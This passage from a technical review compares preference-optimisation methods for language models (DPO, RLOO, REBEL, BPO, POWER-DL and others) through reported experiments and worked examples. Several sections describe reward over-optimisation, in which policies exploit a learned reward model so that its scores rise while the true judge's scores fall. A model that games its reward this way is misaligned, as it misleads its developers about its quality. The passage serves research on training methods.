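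The formula extends to more than two answers. The squared-distance version subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward, for both the implicit and the explicit rewards. If the current policy generates new answers at each step, the gradient is the same as in the reinforcement-learning method RLOO. DPO and RLOO therefore differ only in the distance, the target and the source of the answers, and a developer can change these one at a time.

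### A test with a known judge

To compare these choices, Sun and colleagues treated the scores of a large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the true preferences. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, sampled answers to 120,000 real user prompts and scored them with the reward model. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and a random answer as the rejected one. They then used the same reward model to compare each trained policy's answers with those of its starting model. The table gives win rates on 1,024 new prompts. "Fresh" means the answers came from the policy being trained.

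| Loss | Answers per prompt | Source of answers | Source of signal | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | Starting model | Judge's labels | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| SimPO | 2 | Starting model | Judge's labels | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| KTO | 2 | Starting model | Judge's labels | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| Soft target | 2 | Starting model | Judge's scores | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Soft target | 4 | Starting model | Judge's scores | 70.2% | 77.1% |
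| Squared | 2 | Starting model | Judge's scores | 63.3% | 72.1% |
| Squared | 4 | Starting model | Judge's scores | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| Soft target | 4 | Fresh | Judge's scores | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Squared (RLOO) | 4 | Fresh | Judge's scores | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| Soft target | 4 | Fresh | Learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| Squared (RLOO) | 4 | Fresh | Learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.6% |

Each 8B figure is the average of three runs, and most have 95% intervals narrower than ±2 points. Each 70B figure comes from one run.

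On answers from the starting model, training on exact scores worked no better than training on labels. The soft-target loss performed about as well as DPO, and the squared loss did clearly worse, possibly because the few pairs with the largest score differences dominate its updates. Using four answers instead of two made no consistent difference.

Training on fresh answers instead of pre-collected ones improved every version, by 2 to 18 points. With the 70B model, the soft target beat RLOO by 7 points, and one of the RLOO runs broke down partway through training. The soft-target loss scales each answer's update by a factor between −1 and 1, so one extreme score can't cause a huge update. Repeating the procedure three times with the 70B model and fresh answers raised its win rate on AlpacaEval's prompts to 93.8%. Repetition also helped training on pre-collected answers, and the gap between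 fresh and pre-collected answers narrowed.

The quality of the reward model mattered most. In the last two rows, a reward model trained on the judge's labels replaced the judge, and the policies barely improved on their starting models. The learned model's scores kept rising during training while the judge's scores for the same policies fell. Plain DPO on the judge's labels did far better. Training a policy on reward scores is therefore risky when the reward model has learned only from labels that DPO could use directly. However, Sun and colleagues used the learned model only on fresh answers, which can drift from its training data. They didn't fit a policy to its scores on the original answers, where it should be more reliable.

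Using one judge for training and testing removes a lot of noise. MT-Bench scores in the same study fluctuated too much to separate two training datasets that the judge's scores separated easily. But the test measures only how highly this judge scores a method's policies, and people might rank them differently.

### Scores against labels on fresh answers

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, found a clear advantage for scores. Their method uses the squared loss but measures log-ratios from the current policy instead of a fixed reference. It samples two answers per prompt, fits the difference in their scores, then repeats from the updated policy. If the fit were exact everywhere, each round would give the policy that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. They also prove a weaker guarantee that needs a good fit only on the kinds of answers sampled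 during training.

The comparison method was a version of DPO that samples answers the same way but reduces the score difference to a label. Both methods used the same reward models to train Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones.

| Model size | DPO on fresh labels | PPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 47.2% | 51.7% | 55.1% |
| 2.8B | 63.1% | 67.4% | 70.2% |

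The gap of 7 to 8 points between scores and labels is much larger than the variation of about 1.4 points between seeds. This is the best evidence that using the size of the reward difference between two answers helps. It doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues, who didn't train on labels for fresh answers. As a policy improves, its two answers to a prompt may often be about equally good, and a label then gives a trivial difference the same weight as a large one.

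On pre-collected answers, the advantage looks much smaller. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the best and worst of five answers, scored by ArmoRM. After one round, REBEL had a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 48.3%, compared with 44.9% for DPO on the same pairs. On Arena-Hard, the two methods were only half a point apart. Better tuning might have closed the AlpacaEval gap, because Meng and colleagues' DPO policy, with the same starting model and reward model, did about as well as REBEL. Two more rounds of REBEL raised the AlpacaEval result slightly but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 34.5% to 30.0%. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting caused the drop.

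### Distilling several reward models

Regression offers a simple way to use an ensemble of reward models without training an ensemble of policies. The simplest version would average the score differences. Fisch and colleagues instead choose a cautious objective, in which the policy should improve on the reference policy even according to the least favourable reward model. Their loss fits the policy to whichever reward model already agrees with it best, and adds a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

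$$L = \min_i L_{\mathrm{distill}}(r^i, \pi_\theta) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

Suppose three reward models score a pair of responses, and the differences between the two scores are 0.4, 1.5 and 3.0. The policy's implicit reward difference starts at zero, so the policy first trains towards 0.4, the closest of the three. Because the loss uses only differences, adding a constant to all of one model's scores doesn't change it. Adding a constant can matter when the ensemble's lowest score is used as the reward.

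They tested the method on summarisation data with a deliberate length bias. They relabelled the pairs using a reward model that served as the true standard and somewhat favoured longer summaries. They then selected sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. For the ensemble, they drew five subsets from each set, varying how often the longer summary won, and trained one reward model on each subset.

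When the longer summary was preferred in at most half of the training pairs, every distilled version beat DPO and IPO, and the ensemble usually did best. The ensemble often matched the policy to a reward model whose length bias was the opposite of the training data's. When the longer summary was preferred in more than 60% of pairs, a single distilled reward model did best. Adding only the penalty to ordinary DPO didn't match these gains, so the reward scores themselves seem to matter.

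This evidence applies only to an ensemble built to vary along a known bias. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, which had no added bias, the five-model ensemble won 49.7% of comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%. A single distilled reward model tied with DPO at 48.2% each.

### Scoring one answer at a time

All these losses need at least two answers to a prompt, because the constant $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels only when the loss compares answers. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) makes the constant computable, so that the policy can train on single answers. It replaces an answer's score with its quantile $q$, the share of the reference policy's answers to that prompt that score lower. Apart from ties, the quantiles of the reference policy's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original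 scores were. The constant is therefore the same for every prompt:

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{q/\beta}\,dq = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)$$

When $\beta = 0.1$, $Z$ is about 2,203 and $\beta\log Z$ is 0.77. The policy then fits each answer's implicit reward to $q - 0.77$.

| Quantile | Target implicit reward | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.27 | 15 times less likely |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 3.7 times likelier |
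| 1.0 | 0.23 | 10 times likelier |

Unlike in DPO, each answer has its own target, so good answers should become likelier.

Estimating $Z$ from the original scores would be much harder. With a beta of 0.1, if four sampled answers score 0 and a fifth scores 1, the estimate of $\beta\log Z$ is 0.84, but without the fifth answer it is zero. A quantile estimated from 16 reference answers is also noisy. Its standard error can be as high as 0.125, which becomes 1.25 in the target log-ratio after dividing by beta.

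Quantiles keep more information than labels but less than scores. If all the answers to a prompt are almost equally good, their quantiles still range from 0 to 1, and the policy will learn strong preferences among them.

### Scores for tokens and partial solutions

A reward can also vary from token to token within an answer. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps DPO's labels but weights each token's log-ratio separately. The weights come from an existing DPO policy, whose implicit reward for a token is $\hat r_t$. A token gets a weight of $1+\alpha\hat r_t$ in the chosen answer and $1-\alpha\hat r_t$ in the rejected one. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a token with an implicit reward of 0.4 has a weight of 1.2 in a chosen answer and 0.8 in a rejected one.

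With unequal token weights, the prompt constants no longer cancel. Zhu and colleagues drop them, arguing that they don't depend on the policy and the logistic function always increases. This is valid for one pair, but across a dataset the constants act like a different target margin for each pair, and dropping them changes how much each pair counts. The resulting loss is therefore better seen as a heuristic.

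In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, which covered four settings with models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, TGDPO beat DPO by 1.7 to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval without length control and by 2.2 to 4.3 points on Arena-Hard. Using a stronger DPO policy for guidance hardly helped. When DPO policies that scored 34.8% and 41.7% on AlpacaEval supplied the weights for training new policies, the new policies scored 42.8% and 43.9% respectively, and both reached 34.3% on Arena-Hard. Zhu and colleagues present this as robustness, but it also gives little reason to expect that a better token-level reward model would improve the policy.

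In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) aim to give credit for partly correct reasoning. A language model rates each solution from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence, so a good argument with one arithmetic slip might score 0.5 and a hopeless argument 0.2. They prove that differences in DPO's implicit reward will equal the differences between these ratings.

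The proof assumes that labels favour the better solution with probability $\sigma(\text{rating difference})$. But the labels used in training always favour the higher-rated solution, and the loss given in the paper is the ordinary DPO loss, which has no finite optimum with such labels. The ratings therefore seem to affect the policy mainly by determining which pairs it trains on.

With DeepSeek-R1 8B, Mohsin and colleagues' method won 58.9% of held-out comparisons and binary DPO won 56.4%. With a quarter of the data, binary DPO was ahead by 1.2 points, although they argue that continuous ratings need fewer examples. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, their method solved 79.2% and binary DPO 76.1%, a difference of about five problems. The method also prompts for several solution strategies, repairs weak solutions and trains in two phases, so these gains can't be credited to the ratings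 alone.

### Errors in the scale of the scores

A reward-model error that leaves two answers in the right order doesn't change their label, but it does change the regression target. Doubling every score difference has the same effect as halving beta, and a developer can correct it with $\eta$. Uneven errors are harder to fix. If the reference policy is equally likely to write either of two answers, the true reward difference is 0.2 and beta is 0.1, the best policy chooses the better answer 88% of the time. If the reward model triples the differences on this prompt only, training will push that figure towards 99.8%, and the policy will lose nearly all its variety on that prompt.

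Bradley-Terry training does little to prevent errors in the size of large score differences. Suppose a reward model turns a true difference of 4 into 6. Under the squared loss, this raises the initial push on the policy from 8 to 12. Under the soft target, it raises the push only from 0.48 to 0.50. This is a reason to prefer the soft target when the scores come from a learned reward model.

Regression is safer for close pairs. If the reward model estimates a true difference of 0.1 as −0.1, the label reverses and DPO trains at full strength on the wrong order, while the regression target is off by only 0.2.

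Training on scores lets the policy learn from reward-model improvements that change the gaps between answers' scores without changing their order. An ensemble's scores are easy to average, but the only ensemble here that brought a clear gain was the one Fisch and colleagues designed around length. Calibration should matter more for scores than for labels. If a long answer is truly better by 1.0 and also gets an undeserved bonus of 0.5 for its length, its label is still correct, but regression trains the policy towards a gap of 1.5. Huang and colleagues showed that removing such bonuses improves DPO's training pairs. None of these studies fitted a policy to calibrated scores, so there is no direct evidence that calibration helps regression.

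## When better ranking does not produce better answers

DPO can improve how a policy ranks a pair of answers while making the answers it generates worse. This can happen because ranking accuracy measures only how the model scores finished answers, while the answers users read depend on the probabilities of all the answers the policy might write.

### Likelihood displacement

Suppose that before training, a policy gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.20 and the rejected answer 0.10. The table shows two possible results of DPO.

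| | Before | Chosen answer falls | Chosen answer rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Rejected answer | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| All other answers | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Difference in log-ratios | 0 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| DPO loss (beta = 0.1) | 0.693 | 0.616 | 0.616 |

Both results have the same DPO loss and rank the pair correctly. But in one, the policy writes the chosen answer half as often as before, and the total probability of answers that nobody compared has risen by 0.19. A shared drop in scores does no such harm in a reward model, as described earlier.

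In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the chosen answers. It is benign if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their simplest experiment used prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained most were harmless variants such as "yes".

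The cause is how the output layer represents tokens. It holds one vector per token, and a token becomes more likely when the hidden state points more in that vector's direction. A DPO step moves the hidden state along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, which is (0.5, 0.2) in this invented example.

| Token | Vector | Change in log-odds score | Probability before | Probability after |
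|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1.0, 0.3) | +0.56 | 10% | 23% |
| No (chosen) | (−1.0, 0.4) | −0.42 | 85% | 74% |
| Never (rejected) | (−1.5, 0.2) | −0.71 | 5% | 3% |

"Never" is further from "Yes" than "No" is, so a step away from "Never" is also a step towards "Yes". The example leaves out the update to the token vectors, which on its own would make "No" more likely. The one-token theorem about implicit rewards, described earlier, assumes fixed hidden states, so it cannot show this effect.

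For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score for each pair. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden states from which the policy predicts the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. The score, called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity), is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

"Unintentional Unalignment" ran DPO on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, grouped by CHES score, which measures how similar two answers are using the hidden states of all their tokens. The chosen answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in the set with the lowest scores. Neither the edit distance between the two answers nor the similarity of their final hidden states predicted the fall. This is another reason not to reuse NormBT's distance between final hidden states in DPO.

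### When training to refuse reduces refusals

Displacement also did harm in a realistic setting. Razin and colleagues wanted to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model, used a judge model to identify refusals, and marked a refusal as chosen over an answer that complied. If both answers were refusals or both complied, PairRM picked the chosen one.

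DPO on these on-policy pairs lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal in favour of another very similar one.

A better reward model would probably not have prevented this, because choosing the winner at random between answers of the same kind gave similar results. Removing the similar pairs did help: refusal rates rose when Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Adding a fine-tuning loss on the chosen answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. The pairs that were filtered out had labels that were mostly right or unimportant, whereas data filtering is usually used to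 remove wrong labels.

### Balanced preference optimisation

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, change the loss instead. Balanced preference optimisation (BPO) replaces the reward difference with

$$\min(r_w,\; -\alpha r_l)$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the rejected answer has to fall. Each update acts only on the answer that is further behind. In the first table, with $\alpha = 1$ and the logistic function, the loss is 0.728 when the chosen answer falls and 0.659 when it rises. Starting from 0.693, training therefore no longer benefits from the first result. If the minimum reaches some positive value $\gamma$, the chosen answer must be at least $e^{\gamma/\beta}$ times as likely as under the reference policy.

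BPO fails the reward-difference test because adding a constant to both rewards changes the minimum. It therefore loses DPO's derivation from the reinforcement-learning objective and has no obvious use in an explicit reward model, whose zero point is arbitrary.

Sun and colleagues tested BPO on mathematics, with pairs built from correct and incorrect solutions. They report average accuracy on five benchmarks.

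| Starting model | DPO | BPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.8% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.2% | 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.0% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 42.8% | 48.8% |

The gains are consistent across models but less certain than they look. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4.7 of the 5.7 points come from AIME 2024, where BPO solved nine of the 30 problems and DPO solved two. DPO scored 8 points higher on Minerva Math, one of the other benchmarks. The 46.7% also matches the result with a hinge loss. With DPO's logistic loss and the same $\alpha$ of 0.3, BPO scored 44.5%. Across six loss functions, the new formula added 2.1 points on average.

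### How often the policy favours the chosen answer

A correct implicit ranking only means that the chosen answer gained on the rejected one relative to the reference policy. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, instead measured how often a model gives the chosen answer the higher probability. They also call this ranking accuracy, but it is a stricter test when the reference policy gives the rejected answer the higher probability.

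In tests of preference-trained models, most ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one less than 60% of the time. On validation pairs from AlpacaFarm, two models trained with DPO and two other chat models scored only 40% to 42%. This is partly because chosen answers tend to be longer, which lowers their log-probability. Dividing the log-probability by length raised the scores to 53% or 54%, still little better than guessing.

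The reference policy limits how high this accuracy can go because, as explained earlier, it can leave even the optimal policy favouring the rejected answer. But this limit is too high to explain the low scores. For the same four models, Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training would give 93% to 99% accuracy at the median of the betas they considered.

Part of the explanation is how far the loss has to fall. If the reference policy gives the rejected answer a log-probability higher by $c$, the trained policy favours the chosen answer only when the pair's DPO loss is at or below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. In the first section's worked example, where $c$ was 25 and $\beta$ was 0.1, the implicit ranking was already correct at a loss of 0.474, but the policy would favour the chosen answer only at 0.079 or below.

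DPO rarely corrects the reference policy's ranking errors. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. When the validation loss was lowest, training had reversed fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy had ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the gap between responses in pairs that were already ranked correctly.

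They also tracked the win rate of a Pythia 2.8B policy during training, with GPT-4 as judge. At first, accuracy and win rate rose together. As the policy's parameters moved further from their starting values, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test pairs was still decreasing. A developer who stopped training at the lowest test loss would therefore have stopped too late. Similarly, when they varied the reference policy's influence on the loss, accuracy and win rate moved together if that influence was strong but in opposite directions if it was weak.

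### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Policies trained by reinforcement learning show a similar rise and fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained reward models on labels from a fixed "gold" reward model and measured the gold score as they optimised against the imitations. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

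where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, for example, the score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and is back to its starting value at about 148.

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, yet Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and then fall in quality. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and the hinge loss SLiC, each with seven values of beta, the penalty strength. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. With a weak penalty, policies often did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

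The formula also fits these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well, so the fit doesn't show that the cause is the same. Length is not the whole cause, because adding a length penalty to DPO changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence without removing the decline.

Rafailov and colleagues also compared the policies' implicit ranking accuracy with their win rates. They found almost no relationship for DPO and SLiC, and a weak one for IPO only because larger models were better at both. This is the most direct evidence that improving DPO's ranking accuracy need not improve its answers, although the policies differed in beta, size and training time, not through a deliberate improvement to the loss.

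The same experiments suggest that falling probabilities aren't always a problem, because win rates at first improved as the chosen answers became less likely, and declined only later. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen answers, so those answers resemble the policy's own samples. As explained in the discussion of zero-centred rewards, the average implicit reward of such samples becomes negative as soon as the policy changes.

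This is consistent with the results for BPO. The chosen answers in BPO were correct solutions picked from a mixture of correct and incorrect ones, so a policy could make them more likely by shifting probability away from the incorrect ones. Whether displacement does harm depends on which answers become more likely, and neither the loss nor ranking accuracy on the training pairs measures that.

### Answers that the data barely cover

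*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) traces some of these failures to answers that appear in very few comparisons. Suppose answer A is good and common in the data, while answer C is worse by a reward of 1 and appears in only one comparison. C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison, and if it wins, DPO raises it above A. A good answer that appears only once can also lose by chance, which makes the policy worse than it was at the start.

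They prove that DPO, IPO and SimPO can suffer from both problems. In their examples, the chance of a substantial loss is at least about 10%, even with a large dataset. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy doesn't prevent this, because even a small change in the policy can do harm. An ordinary reward model trained on the single comparison would also overrate C, so this weakness isn't specific to DPO.

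Their method, POWER-DL, has two parts. POWER uses log-probabilities per token, as SimPO does, and adds a fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer:

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+1}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+1}{|y_l|}\right]\right) - \eta\beta\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The +1 terms come from the derivation and hardly matter in practice. For answers of 200 and 300 tokens, they change the value in brackets by 0.0017.

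The other part, dynamic labels, protects good answers that lose by chance. Each label starts at 1 and moves towards the value at which the pair would stop changing the policy. For a pair with one label, that value is the policy's current preference probability. If the probability stays at 0.5 and the label moves a tenth of the remaining distance each time, the label goes from 1 to 0.95, then 0.905, and the pair's influence fades. Frequently compared answers change the policy before their influence fades. The proof covers repeated comparisons among a few choices, but most pairs in a language dataset appear only once, so experiments are needed to show how well dynamic labels work there.

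Rashidinejad and Tian trained Llama 3 8B on the HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback datasets. They started from either a lightly fine-tuned base model or the Instruct model, and used on-policy pairs for the Instruct model. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates.

| Dataset and starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, base | 8.0% | 18.5% | 25.4% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
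| HelpSteer2, Instruct | 33.4% | 40.9% | 43.2% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
| UltraFeedback, base | 4.8% | 22.5% | 24.4% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| UltraFeedback, Instruct | 33.4% | 44.2% | 43.2% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

POWER-DL did best in every setting, and dynamic labels accounted for 2 to 4 points. The largest gain over DPO came with a base model and answers from other models, where the theory predicts the worst problems. But the comparison methods may not have performed as well as they can. In a setting much like the last row, Meng and colleagues' SimPO policy had scored higher than POWER-DL, and their DPO policy nearly as high. The results also measure only win rates, so they don't show that the gains came from better treatment of rare answers.

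### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

In reinforcement learning, a more accurate reward model can also produce a worse policy if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write, because training is then slow. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They measure how much the scores differ with reward variance, the variance of the scores across the policy's answers to a prompt.

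In the invented example below, a policy writes three answers with equal probability. A is truly the best and C the worst.

| | Accurate reward model | Rough reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for A, B and C | 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 | 1.0, 0.0, 0.2 |
| Correct pairs | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | 0.00007 | 0.19 |
| First reinforcement-learning push on A | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Best-and-worst pair for DPO | A over C | A over B |

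The push on an answer equals its probability times the gap between its score and the average. The rough model therefore raises A 60 times as fast, even though it ranks B and C wrongly. Razin and colleagues prove that, as the variance falls, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer.

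Multiplying all the scores by a constant would solve the problem in this example, but it would not help a reward model that gives widely different scores to unlikely answers and nearly identical scores to likely ones. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same scale to make the comparison fair.

They used ArmoRM as the true reward and trained five reward models on its labels, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own answers. They also made a version of ArmoRM that kept its rankings but compressed its scores. The table leaves out two of the five trained models, whose shares fell between those of the models shown.

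| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Pythia 2.8B policies improved more slowly with the compressed reward than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, a learned reward model worked better than the true reward. With longer training, progress under the learned models levelled off earlier and sometimes reversed, so accuracy still mattered.

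After one epoch, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation depends on the artificially compressed model. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rose together, so we can't tell from those five which was responsible. In a separate test with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's score the most but not the true reward, because the model was inaccurate.

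### Whether reward variance matters for DPO

The argument about slow training doesn't apply to DPO on on-policy pairs if the reward model supplies only labels, because compressing the scores doesn't change the labels. In the example, each reward model gives DPO one pair, and the initial training signal is equally strong for both, but the accurate model's pair is better. The argument also doesn't apply to best-of-n sampling, for which Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

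Low reward variance can still be a warning sign in DPO when the answers really are about equally good. For example, if both sampled answers to a prompt were refusals, a reward for refusing would score them equally, and reinforcement learning on those samples would leave the policy almost unchanged. If one refusal is arbitrarily labelled the winner, DPO trains on the pair at full strength and can cause displacement. Reinforcement learning needs a reward model that spreads such scores further apart only if there is a real difference to learn, and DPO may do better if the pair is removed.

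Low variance in reward scores affects losses that fit the policy to those scores. The scaling factor $\eta$ can correct a uniform compression of the scores, but if the reward model compresses only the differences between answers the policy is likely to write, the policy will learn too little about those answers.

A real reward model also makes errors, which reverse more labels when the scores are close together. These reversals lower its ranking accuracy on the policy's own answers, so for label-based DPO that accuracy already accounts for them. Accuracy on other models' answers can be misleading. In the table above, the reward model trained on UltraFeedback answers was the most accurate of the three trained models on those answers and the least accurate on the policy's own. A developer who chose a labeller by its accuracy on UltraFeedback answers would have picked the model likely to mislabel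 the most on-policy pairs. Razin and colleagues used these reward models for reinforcement learning and left the role of accuracy in other alignment methods to future work.
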